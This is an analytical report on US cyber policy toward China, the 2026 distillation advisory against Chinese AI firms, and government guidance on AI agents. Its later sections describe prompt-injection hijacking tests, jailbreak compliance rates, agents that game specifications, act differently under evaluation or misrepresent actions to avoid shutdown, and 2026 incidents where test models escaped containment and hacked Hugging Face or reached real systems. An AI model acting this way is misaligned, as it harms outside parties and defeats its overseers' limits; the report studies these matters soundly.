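The administration also wanted to make CISA permanently smaller. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025) reported a plan to cut funded positions from about 3,732 to 2,649 and the budget by nearly $500 million. The administration asked for further cuts for 2027. ASIS International's *2027 federal budget proposal* found a cut of $707 million in the budget's summary but roughly $360 million in its appendix. By the time of a Senate hearing in November 2026, the usual figures were $385 million and about 867 positions, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's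 CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Congress could refuse these requests, but staff had already left. Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026) claims that most of those who left were senior career officials.

The Trump administration's weakening of CISA seems to have had little to do with China. CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, contradicted Trump's false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cites a source familiar with Trump's thinking, who said that when the president hears "CISA" he thinks of Krebs, not of dams or telephone networks. This is one anonymous source's account, but it fits the history. The administration says it wanted the agency to concentrate on protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure.

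The proposed cuts don't fit that explanation very well, because they would also affect infrastructure protection. At the hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin said they would hit the programs that tell utilities and states about threats. That July, she said, CISA had found a threat to water systems, and its staff had then briefed officials around the country. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to run CISA, called it one of the country's few truly defensive cybersecurity agencies. He wouldn't say whether he wanted a larger budget, and said more money doesn't necessarily mean more security.

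Two other defensive measures ended in the same period. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Salt Typhoon. The board's officials and industry experts examined major breaches to work out what had gone wrong. In its 2024 report on an earlier Chinese break-in at Microsoft, the board blamed the hackers but also described a series of avoidable mistakes by the company. An equally frank report on the telephone companies might have been the best answer to people who think talk of China distracts Americans from their own weak security.

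Shortly before Trump took office, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, responded to Salt Typhoon by ruling that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks. In November 2025 it voted to reverse the ruling. So the government gave up both the inquiry into weaknesses in telephone networks and a rule meant to fix them, while it kept telling the public that Chinese hackers had exploited those weaknesses.

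CISA's staffing has recovered a little since then. In March 2026 its leaders announced plans to hire more than 300 people, although the administration's budget for the following year still proposed to eliminate hundreds of positions. House Democrats pointed out the contradiction in an August letter and asked Congress's auditors to investigate how the losses had affected CISA's work (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). On 25 November the White House said CISA had added more than 200 people, expected to hire over 400 more and was exempt from the usual hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees that month than in January 2025, so the planned hires would probably still leave it several hundred short. It is unclear whether concern about China contributed to the change, because by then many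 officials were more worried about hackers using AI.

The warnings may have persuaded some companies to pay for defense, as CISA's defenders hoped a concrete enemy would, but they didn't protect the agency's own budget. That outcome also fits poorly with the critics' securitization theory, which would lead one to expect the people who sound the alarm to gain power from it. The critics' narrower complaint, that an audience chooses its own response to a threat, fits much better. Congress and the White House heard about the same Chinese hackers and found new money for offense while the main civilian defensive agency shrank.

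*Trump's Cyber Strategy* (Fattahi, 2026) describes this as a practical problem, because the government has announced large ambitions while weakening the institutions needed to carry them out. It may also change how American policy looks from Beijing. In Jervis's terms, a Chinese analyst who compared the budgets in 2025 would have seen the United States cutting spending on defensive capabilities while buying offensive ones.

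### Beijing's replies

China publicly responded to the warnings about Volt Typhoon by saying that the Americans had made it up. The National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a Chinese government body, published three reports on the subject in 2024. In the first, that April, it argued that the technical evidence pointed to an ordinary ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented the link to the Chinese state to get money from Congress. In the third, in October, it added that American intelligence agencies have software for disguising their own hacking as another country's.

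The accusation about money contains a little truth, as Wray's plea for the FBI's budget showed, but an agency can have a financial interest in a real threat. Agencies from four other countries also signed the main advisory, and none of them gets its budget from the US Congress. CISA itself gained little money from the warnings. The claim about disguises is even weaker, because owning such software doesn't show that anyone used it here.

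These reports pass the test for influence because they openly responded to the American advisories and would have had nothing to respond to without them. So the warnings did make the public argument between the two governments worse. However, China already had a habit of accusing the United States of hacking. In September 2022, eight months before the first Volt Typhoon advisory, it blamed the National Security Agency for breaking into a university in Xi'an that does military research.

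China's accusations have since become more specific. In April 2025 police in the Chinese city of Harbin named three people they said were NSA agents and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the center that keeps the country's official time. The accusations resemble American ones, with named culprits and lists of tools. Chinese officials may have learned from the Americans that public attribution is a useful weapon. The White House also listed it as one in its 2026 strategy, promising to "unveil and embarrass online espionage" in the same passage as dismantling networks and imposing sanctions. This makes it harder to argue that naming an attacker is only a way to help the victims.

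Chinese officials may have been more candid in private. American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The following April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese side had acknowledged being behind the intrusions and linked them to growing American support for Taiwan. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the report, *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, the Americans were startled because Chinese officials normally blamed criminals.

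The Chinese remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", and most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission, according to a Journal passage quoted by the security expert Schneier in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. The public therefore has anonymous accounts of how the Americans interpreted Chinese hints. Some outlets made the remarks sound like a confession. WLS-AM's *China admits conducting cyberattacks against US* (2025) says a top Chinese leader admitted to the attacks. Dakota Cary, a consultant at SentinelOne, told the Journal that an official would probably say such a thing only on instructions from the top of Xi's government, which would make the hint deliberate.

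At the meeting, the Chinese officials reportedly gave Taiwan as their reason. Nobody has reported that they complained about CISA's advisories, and the oldest known intrusions began years before the advisories appeared. Governments don't always give their real reasons, and Taiwan would be a convenient one for a delegation that wanted to warn the Americans off. But the explanation matches what the American agencies had inferred from the choice of targets.

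Publicity may still have helped Beijing. The threat of blackouts can deter Washington from intervening over Taiwan only if Washington knows that China could cause them. Volt Typhoon's hackers worked hard to stay hidden, so deterrence probably wasn't their original aim. But once CISA and its partners had publicized the danger, a Chinese diplomat could use it as a threat with a few vague remarks. CISA and its partners also told companies how to find and remove the hackers, which makes the threat less credible over time. Whether the publicity helped CISA more than Beijing depends on how many companies followed that advice.

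### Restraint while the warnings continued

The Trump administration backed down fairly easily over Salt Typhoon, which should have been difficult if the warnings had trapped American leaders in a cycle of hostility. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the hacks to avoid endangering a trade truce, and had also decided against major new export controls. Reuters relayed the story in *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce* but could not immediately verify it.

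Other decisions from the same months point the same way. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) reported that the administration had still not publicly responded to Salt Typhoon, and that Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reported that the government had also put several security measures against Chinese technology on hold. The companies approached for comment included China's three state-owned telephone carriers and the router maker TP-Link, which says it is an independent American company and denies being a security risk.

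The chip sale is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of Chinese hackers drives the AI race. Advanced chips are among the things China most needs to catch up, yet Trump approved the sale less than four months after CISA and its partners described Salt Typhoon's worldwide campaign. He had heard about Chinese hackers for years, and they had reportedly reached his own phone. China's control over rare earths, the metals that many electronic products require, seems to have mattered more. The United States still kept its controls on Nvidia's best chips, so the rivalry hadn't ended.

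Matt Pearl of the think tank CSIS was less optimistic. He told Axios that earlier administrations had also toned down their criticism of China during economic negotiations, and that it would be unfortunate if this were more than a short-term tactic. He thought that by holding back, "we've made ourselves into a big target". In his view, restraint teaches China that it can hack American companies with few consequences.

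American agencies kept naming China throughout. In August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI seized internet domains linked to a long-running Chinese hacking campaign against infrastructure (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). In September the agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models. Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced that they would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. In October CISA and its partners named Integrity Technology Group in their next advisory.

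ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements of their AI talks, which are almost identical apart from the name. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments said the next exchange would take place by or in November.

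Military contacts improved as well. Defense officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for a working group on preventing and managing crises, according to *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, the Ukrainian outlet UA.News' summary of a South China Morning Post report. China had suspended a military hotline in August 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House. It agreed to restore the line in November 2023. Six months earlier, a joint advisory from CISA and its partners had first accused China of living off the land in American infrastructure, but that evidently didn't prevent the agreement.

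None of this proves that the warnings were harmless. Relations might have improved sooner without them, and there is no way to observe whether they would have. Contacts through the restored hotline were also limited, which reduced its value. But the record does show that a government can keep naming China as a threat and still cooperate with it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the AI talks in more detail in a speech on American relations with China that November. According to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, he said that he had no illusions about the competition between the two countries, but that they should cooperate to reduce the risks of AI. The two governments expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China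 Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its account agrees with UA.News'. People worried about misalignment would want the two governments to discuss these subjects.

The years of accusation and denial could do the most damage in the incident channel. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's computers and starts breaking into hospitals in Shanghai. An American official calls Beijing to say that no person ordered the attack and that the company is trying to stop it. The Chinese official who answers works for a government that has said for years that American agencies disguise their hacking as someone else's. If the agent were Chinese and the hospitals were in Chicago, the American taking the call would remember Beijing's claim that Volt Typhoon was a criminal gang. The channel will be useful only if each side can give the other enough technical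 evidence to believe an account that would otherwise sound like an excuse.

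## Has the China framing entered CISA's work with AI companies?

CISA's partnership with AI companies began with little talk of China. In 2024 the agency set up an AI group, JCDC.AI, within its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which it uses to plan and share information with technology companies, other agencies and foreign governments. That June, more than 50 specialists from government and industry, including people from Microsoft and OpenAI, spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia rehearsing their response to a cyber incident involving an AI system.

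Much of the exercise was about who should share information with whom. Suppose a bank's AI assistant starts revealing customers' account details. The cause could be the bank's own settings, a flaw in the model, or a break-in at the cloud company that runs it. The bank, the model's developer and the cloud company might each have only part of the evidence, and their lawyers might prefer to keep it private.

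The group's playbook came out on 14 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as guidance for AI providers, developers and adopters on voluntarily sharing information with the agency and its partners. The playbook defines an AI security incident much like any other cyber incident, as something that, without lawful authority, threatens a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Copying a model's weights or tampering with its training data would count. The definition fits less well when a model misbehaves without having been attacked.

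In its announcement, CISA (2025) said the playbook could help protect organizations from "emerging AI threats" and did not single out a country. The bank in the example would follow the same steps whether or not the attacker worked for the Chinese government. Easterly, who had spent the previous year warning about China, was still CISA's director. So the agency's leaders could name China when they discussed water systems without doing the same for AI.

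### What the agencies alleged

Twenty months later, on 8 September 2026, CISA joined the NSA and the FBI in publishing an advisory on distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs.

Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that developers routinely use distillation on their own models. Google, for example, distills its large Gemini models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. A company that wants its model to be better at reading contracts could pay lawyers to write thousands of worked answers, or it could put the questions to a better model and train on the replies. The dispute is about companies that do this to a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms, to compete with it.

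NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

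The agencies alleged that DeepSeek used American models to generate training data for its R1 and V3 models, in areas such as reasoning and legal work. They alleged that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies also said the companies spread their traffic across many accounts, cloud services and resellers to disguise it, which also got them around the American developers' bans on users in China.

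The agencies thought all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as one that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct. That is a much weaker claim than the one about Volt Typhoon, because a government can be aware of a great deal that its companies do without directing it.

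The agencies asked American developers to detect suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share their findings with other developers and cloud companies. Sharing findings makes sense because the traffic is so spread out. Toner cites a report in which Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies using over 24,000 accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly make in a few weeks.

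### How strong the evidence is

Toner, who runs a research center on security and technology at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported it by then. The companies can see who sends requests to their models, but outsiders can't easily check their reports.

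The agencies went further and claimed that distillation was the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models, not just a supplement. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone can't show how much the companies relied on distillation rather than their own work.

Toner was more cautious. She thought the public evidence didn't show how much distillation had helped Chinese developers, and that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they kept up. A company can't obtain a whole model through distillation and still needs researchers, chips and its own training process. She also warned Congress against making policy on the assumption that Chinese progress comes entirely from theft.

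The numbers are compatible with either view. Toner says developers train leading models on trillions of words, and ten billion distilled tokens would be well under 1 percent of that. But developers usually teach a model to reason late in training, using far fewer but better examples, and a few billion good tokens could matter a lot at that stage.

Some details in the advisory are also odd. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period ended and months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. The models they say Moonshot distilled include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and modify, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed to get around any access restrictions to use it. These slips don't clear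 either company, but one would expect fewer of them in a document that accuses companies by name.

The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's report that it spent about $5.6 million to train V3, a figure that had alarmed investors in American AI companies. They called the figure misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls this the advisory's sharpest line. DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. Many people did misread the number, but correcting them is a strange job for a cybersecurity advisory, since it doesn't help anyone detect or stop a suspicious account.

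### What network defense has to do with a lead

The advisory is most revealing when it says distillation is "threatening U.S. technological leadership". MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* quotes a similar statement from Andersen, CISA's acting director, who mentioned "America's global competitiveness" and urged companies to protect themselves from campaigns that "threaten to close the gap". The NSA's announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, refers to "the frontier AI race".

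This is new for CISA. Its warnings about Volt Typhoon concerned people losing water or electricity, and those about Salt Typhoon concerned people's phone calls. If Moonshot's next model is as good as Anthropic's, Anthropic may lose customers, but nobody loses electricity. It is unclear what that has to do with defending networks.

The agencies' best answer has three parts, the most convincing of which is unauthorized access. The companies allegedly used disguised accounts and intermediaries to reach services they weren't allowed to use. Criminals do the same to get an AI model's help writing scams, and Toner treats distillation as one example of a broader kind of misuse that developers already try to detect. Advising companies on how to spot fake accounts is ordinary security work.

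But the access was unauthorized mainly because it broke a contract. Distillers can pay for a subscription, ask questions and save the answers without breaking into a developer's network or copying its weights. Toner says the American developers considered this a breach of their terms of service, though she adds that recreating a competitor's training data could count as improperly acquiring trade secrets. When a customer breaks a contract, a company usually sues or closes the account.

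The agencies also say that distillers evade safeguards. Someone who can trick a model into revealing step-by-step reasoning that its developer has hidden might also be able to trick it into giving dangerous help. The copies may also be less safe. In April, the White House warned that distillation could weaken safety features, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). A company that collects only a model's best answers about software might end up with a model that is good at hacking and has never learned to refuse. This is a good reason to worry about distillation by anyone, including an American start-up.

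The remaining argument is that stolen capability has military uses. The NSA's announcement says better Chinese models improve China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. That is plausible, and the FBI found that attackers using the ARTEX hacking tool mostly ran it on Chinese models. However, by the same reasoning, almost any improvement in Chinese technology would be a matter for CISA. If a Chinese company invented a better training method without copying anyone, the military consequences would be the same, and network defense could not prevent them.

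People worried about AI safety could defend the American lead because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a larger lead can be more careful. But neither Andersen's statement nor the advisory's summary includes a request that developers use any time they gain for testing. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because the Chinese distill American models, "they can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). If he is right, distillation can shrink the American lead but can't end it, and the advisory is somewhat more alarming than necessary.

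CISA also has more to offer against other kinds of theft, which involve the kinds of intrusion a network defense agency knows how to prevent. Toner considers model weights the most important thing to protect, and she lists several thefts that did not involve distillation. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a Google employee took confidential files on AI chips, and in the spring of 2026 hackers stole four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data. She warns that concentrating on distillation could draw effort away from such threats.

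### Side effects of the remedies

Most of the advisory's advice on detection would work against any distiller, whether or not it is Chinese. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that immediately reach their usage limits. The agencies also sorted the distillers' methods using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog that organizes attacks on AI systems by technique.

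Honest customers can look suspicious too. For example, an Ohio company might run an American model around the clock to summarize hospital records, and it may well use its full allowance from the first day. Toner expects that many measures against distillation would wrongly flag legitimate users. One suggestion from the agencies is to move suspected distillers to a less capable model without telling them. If the developer guessed wrong, the hospital's doctors would get worse summaries, and neither they nor the company would know why.

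Quietly changing answers could also spoil safety research. An outside researcher who sends a model thousands of strange questions to test whether it lies might be mistaken for a distiller, and then publish results about a model that ordinary customers never see. The agencies seem to have considered this, since they said developers should inform AI safety researchers and third-party evaluators when they change a model. That would help evaluators the developer already knows, but not outsiders such as a graduate student with an ordinary account.

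Another suggestion is to limit how much reasoning a model's answers include. Anyone trying to distill the model would then learn less from it, but so would anyone checking whether it reached its conclusions honestly. Toner told the senators that concern about intellectual property must not become an excuse for hiding information about risks. She pointed out the information the public most needs, such as the results of safety tests, overlaps very little with the secrets companies need to protect.

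### Beijing's reply and the American developers

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day, in a statement that the National Law Review published in translation. Its spokesperson called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by companies worldwide, including American ones. The spokesperson also said American security agencies were tying "the interests of individual companies and capital to national security".

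The claim about common practice is half right, since the agencies themselves called distillation legitimate and useful. The ministry added that American companies distill Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard. But several leading Chinese developers publish their models for others to use and modify, whereas the American developers in the advisory mostly forbid competitors to train on theirs. Distilling a model that is freely offered is different from using a disguised account to distill one whose developer has refused permission. The ministry didn't discuss the disguised accounts, but it called American developers' bans on users in certain countries unfair, which is perhaps as close as it could come to defending people who evade them.

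The complaint about private interests is harder to dismiss. American developers had been making these accusations for some time. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024, and after R1 came out, David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic made more detailed accusations in February 2026.

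These companies had much to gain from official support. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News said Chinese models such as Kimi K3 were winning users in the United States, partly because some people see them as more efficient and affordable. An American bank choosing between Claude and Kimi might hesitate after three security agencies have said that Kimi's developer copies other people's work. The government also endorsed the American companies' terms of use and encouraged them to share information about suspicious customers with competitors, which they might otherwise avoid for fear of antitrust law. CyberScoop notes that the same companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organizations who say the companies trained their own models on work taken without permission.

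None of this makes the accusations false, since an accuser can benefit from a true accusation. But the ministry's argument will sound reasonable to many people outside the United States, who would find it much harder to sympathize with someone who breaks into a water utility. No allied agency signed the advisory, which may be relevant. Agencies from nine other countries had joined CISA's April 2026 warning about hijacked devices, probably because hijacked routers threaten them all, but their governments have much less reason to protect Anthropic's lead over Moonshot.

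The ministry ended by saying that it was willing to discuss AI with Washington, but threatened to "resolutely take countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. The two governments still agreed on AI talks later that month, so the advisory didn't do much immediate damage to diplomacy. But it gives Beijing an official American document to cite when it claims that security warnings are a form of economic competition, and Beijing could use that argument against CISA's better-founded warnings too.

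### The playbook and the advisory compared

The differences between CISA's two AI publications are clearest side by side.

| | Playbook, January 2025 | Distillation advisory, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Cyber incidents involving AI systems, whoever causes them | Six Chinese companies training on American models' answers |
| Victim | Organizations that supply, develop or use AI | American developers of leading models, and the American lead |
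| Remedy | Voluntarily share information with CISA and its partners | Detect suspicious accounts, alter their answers, share information |
| Audience | AI providers, developers and adopters, and infrastructure owners | Mainly American AI developers, with the cloud companies and resellers that carry their traffic |

The threat has changed the most, from any attack on AI to the behavior of particular foreign competitors. The victim has changed too, though less obviously. The playbook also covers organizations that use AI, such as the bank with the leaking assistant, while the advisory mainly treats customers as potential suspects and developers as the organizations that need protection.

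The remedies have more in common. Both documents ask companies to share information because each company sees only part of the problem, and a developer could use the contacts it made through the playbook to act on the advisory. But companies are usually much more willing to share bad news about someone else, as the advisory asks, than about their own systems, as the playbook asks. If CISA comes to know AI developers mainly as victims of Chinese copying, it may find it harder to ask them awkward questions about their own security.

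### Testing models from both countries

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a useful comparison with CISA because it tests how models behave and has examined both Chinese and American ones. In autumn 2025 it published an evaluation that compared three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

CAISI tested whether an outsider could hijack an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email so that an agent sorting the inbox sends the owner's passwords to a stranger. It found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using American models. CAISI also made openly harmful requests using a common trick for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's model complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

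These results are much more useful to a customer than the accusation of distillation. A company that installs an agent needs to know whether a stranger can take it over, and has little need to know whose answers it was trained on. The same test can also reflect badly on an American developer. In 2025 CAISI's staff found a way to take control of computers that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using, and OpenAI fixed the flaws.

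The China-threat framing also appeared in CAISI's work. In its 2025 AI plan, the White House told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and CAISI did so in its DeepSeek evaluation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance. CAISI also treated the two countries' developers differently. It tested OpenAI's agent in cooperation with the company, which could fix the problems before the public heard about them, but it published DeepSeek's failings in a report with a press release. This difference was partly unavoidable, since DeepSeek had no such arrangement with the US government, but someone who read only the headlines would conclude that unsafe AI comes mostly from China.

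Even so, CAISI's approach would remain useful if relations with China improved, because it measures what a model does. Anyone can repeat the measurements on models from other countries, such as France.

### Whose policy it was

The advisory's format resembles that of CISA's earlier advisories on routers, so it could be read as CISA extending the same habits to AI. The title begins with China, the text lists techniques and warning signs, and the recommendations end with a call to share information. The NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* page lists it in the same series as advisories about Chinese hackers.

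But the main accusation came from the White House. On 23 April 2026, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a memo from Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. The advisory's title repeats his phrase "industrial-scale campaigns" almost word for word. Kratsios described networks of proxy accounts and, according to New Kerala, promised to share intelligence with American companies and develop best practices for them, which the advisory largely does.

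Other parts of the government had also acted before CISA. TechRadar reported that the State Department sent a cable to "warn of the risks" of using models distilled from American ones. According to CyberScoop, Kratsios accused Moonshot in June of distilling Fable 5, an accusation the advisory repeats.

CISA doesn't seem to have led the advisory either. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* says the NSA released it "in collaboration with" CISA and the FBI. The NSA and FBI would probably have published much the same document without CISA.

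When CISA publishes on its own, it still seems to describe AI attacks without naming a country. The playbook came from a different administration, so its contrast with the advisory could simply reflect the change of president. But CISA's November 2026 alert on AI hacking tools came from the current administration, and it apparently named no country either.

The advisory therefore mostly expressed a policy set elsewhere, which CISA helped to present as network defense. But CISA bears some blame, because Andersen could have limited his statement to disguised accounts and evaded safeguards, which are a proper concern for his agency, and he chose to talk about the gap between American and Chinese companies as well. CISA could fairly say that its Volt Typhoon warnings didn't contain the conclusions politicians drew about the rivalry, but it can't say that about this advisory, which includes such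 a conclusion in its text.

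## Does attention to China displace concern about misalignment?

CISA's part in the distillation advisory doesn't show that the agency neglects misaligned AI. Concern about China and concern about misalignment could be related in at least three ways, and each would have a different effect on what the agencies publish.

If the critics are right about displacement, agencies that are busy with China should publish little about AI systems that misbehave on their own, or should blame the misbehavior on an enemy. If the two concerns are largely independent, officials should write about China after finding Chinese hackers and about AI agents after an agent breaks into something. If security work instead makes agencies readier to take misalignment seriously, the topic should appear early in ordinary security guidance written by people who usually deal with hackers.

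More than one of these could be true. CISA's staff might write good guidance on misbehaving AI agents because they already know how to contain intruders, while Congress funds only work on China.

### Guidance from before the incidents

The best early evidence is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published around 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It covers AI agents, which use a language model to plan and then act through tools such as email accounts and databases, often without waiting for a person's approval.

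*US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists the five groups into which the agencies sorted the dangers. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs, and design and configuration risks come from setting it up badly. Structural risks arise when connected agents pass errors to one another. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent did what, or why. Behavior risks cover agents that act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable.

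Much of the material on behavior risks could have come from an AI safety organization. Under "goal misalignment", the agencies described an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and so disables security updates, because they require a restart. This is called specification gaming, in which an agent follows its literal instructions in a way that defeats their purpose. The agencies also warned that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, or hide security flaws they have found. They added that agents can develop abilities nobody planned and combine tools in unexpected ways. Only the last kind of behavior risk, in which someone tricks or corrupts an agent, requires an attacker.

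The agencies' examples are more traditional. To illustrate behavior risks, they described a malicious insider who asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. The examples for privilege and design risks also depend on a malicious person. The passage on "rogue agents" is about agents that someone has compromised, for instance through stolen passwords or tampered software. The agencies recognized that an agent can go wrong without an attacker, but their examples usually include one. This is a mild case of threat models displacing concern about misalignment. China had little to do with it, because the agencies wrote of "malicious actors" throughout their account of the risks and blamed no country.

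The agencies' advice fits the support view well. They told organizations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity work instead of treating it as a separate discipline. They said an agent should have its own identity and the least access it needs, that it should be unable to change its own permissions, and that a person should approve important steps. These are familiar precautions against hackers and careless employees. The agencies also recommended precautions specific to AI, such as testing for specification gaming and varying test conditions to see whether the agent's behavior changes. For now, they advised organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information.

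The US government also planned for misbehaving AI at a workshop on AI incidents, held on 14 May by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and houses CAISI. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the workshop, divides incidents into attacks on AI systems, using the definition in CISA's 2025 playbook, and harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. Its examples of malfunction include reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Its examples of misuse include a foreign state using AI accounts to run cyberattacks, and someone using distillation to make an uncensored model. The same slide thus covered both hostile governments and misbehaving models, and NIST planned guidance that would address both.

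In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House instructed NIST to help prepare for AI system failures that affect critical services. Those failures would include a model that simply stops working, so the instruction shows only a limited interest in misalignment. Still, in the same plan, the White House both announced a race for global dominance and requested the work that led to the guidance on misbehaving agents.

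### Agents that broke out

Starting in July 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their own agents had done things nobody asked them to do. The most serious, described in TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*, began with an OpenAI test of how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software to the test machines and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to do better on the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced that an AI agent was responsible before OpenAI disclosed whose agent it was.

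Other incidents owed more to human mistakes. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the organizations it contacted hadn't noticed. In one case a model published a malicious software package to a public library, and real computers installed it. OpenAI had a similar problem in a test run with an outside company, Irregular. The model had been told it had no internet access when it did, and the name of its fictional target happened to match a real website. The model attacked the real site, treating it as part of the exercise.

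SC Media's columnist argues that people should distinguish between these failures, which seems right. A model that attacks a real website because its testers mixed up the names is doing roughly what it was told, but to the wrong target. The models that reached Hugging Face had to defeat the barriers meant to hold them. Both are misalignment in the broad sense that nobody intended the actions, but the second is much better evidence that a model will try to get past its operators' limits to reach a goal.

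The number of incidents is uncertain. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 incidents between July and October, and that roughly half of them affected an outside party. By his own tally, the real number is probably over 80.

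Ordinary customers' agents also misbehaved, on a smaller scale. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The directorate said this was the goal misalignment described in the May guidance. It evidently found the idea useful for explaining real events.

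Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress introduced a bill to require AI developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The independence view predicts this reaction. Lawmakers had been hearing about China for years, but they still noticed when an American company's AI broke into another American company.

### The October practices

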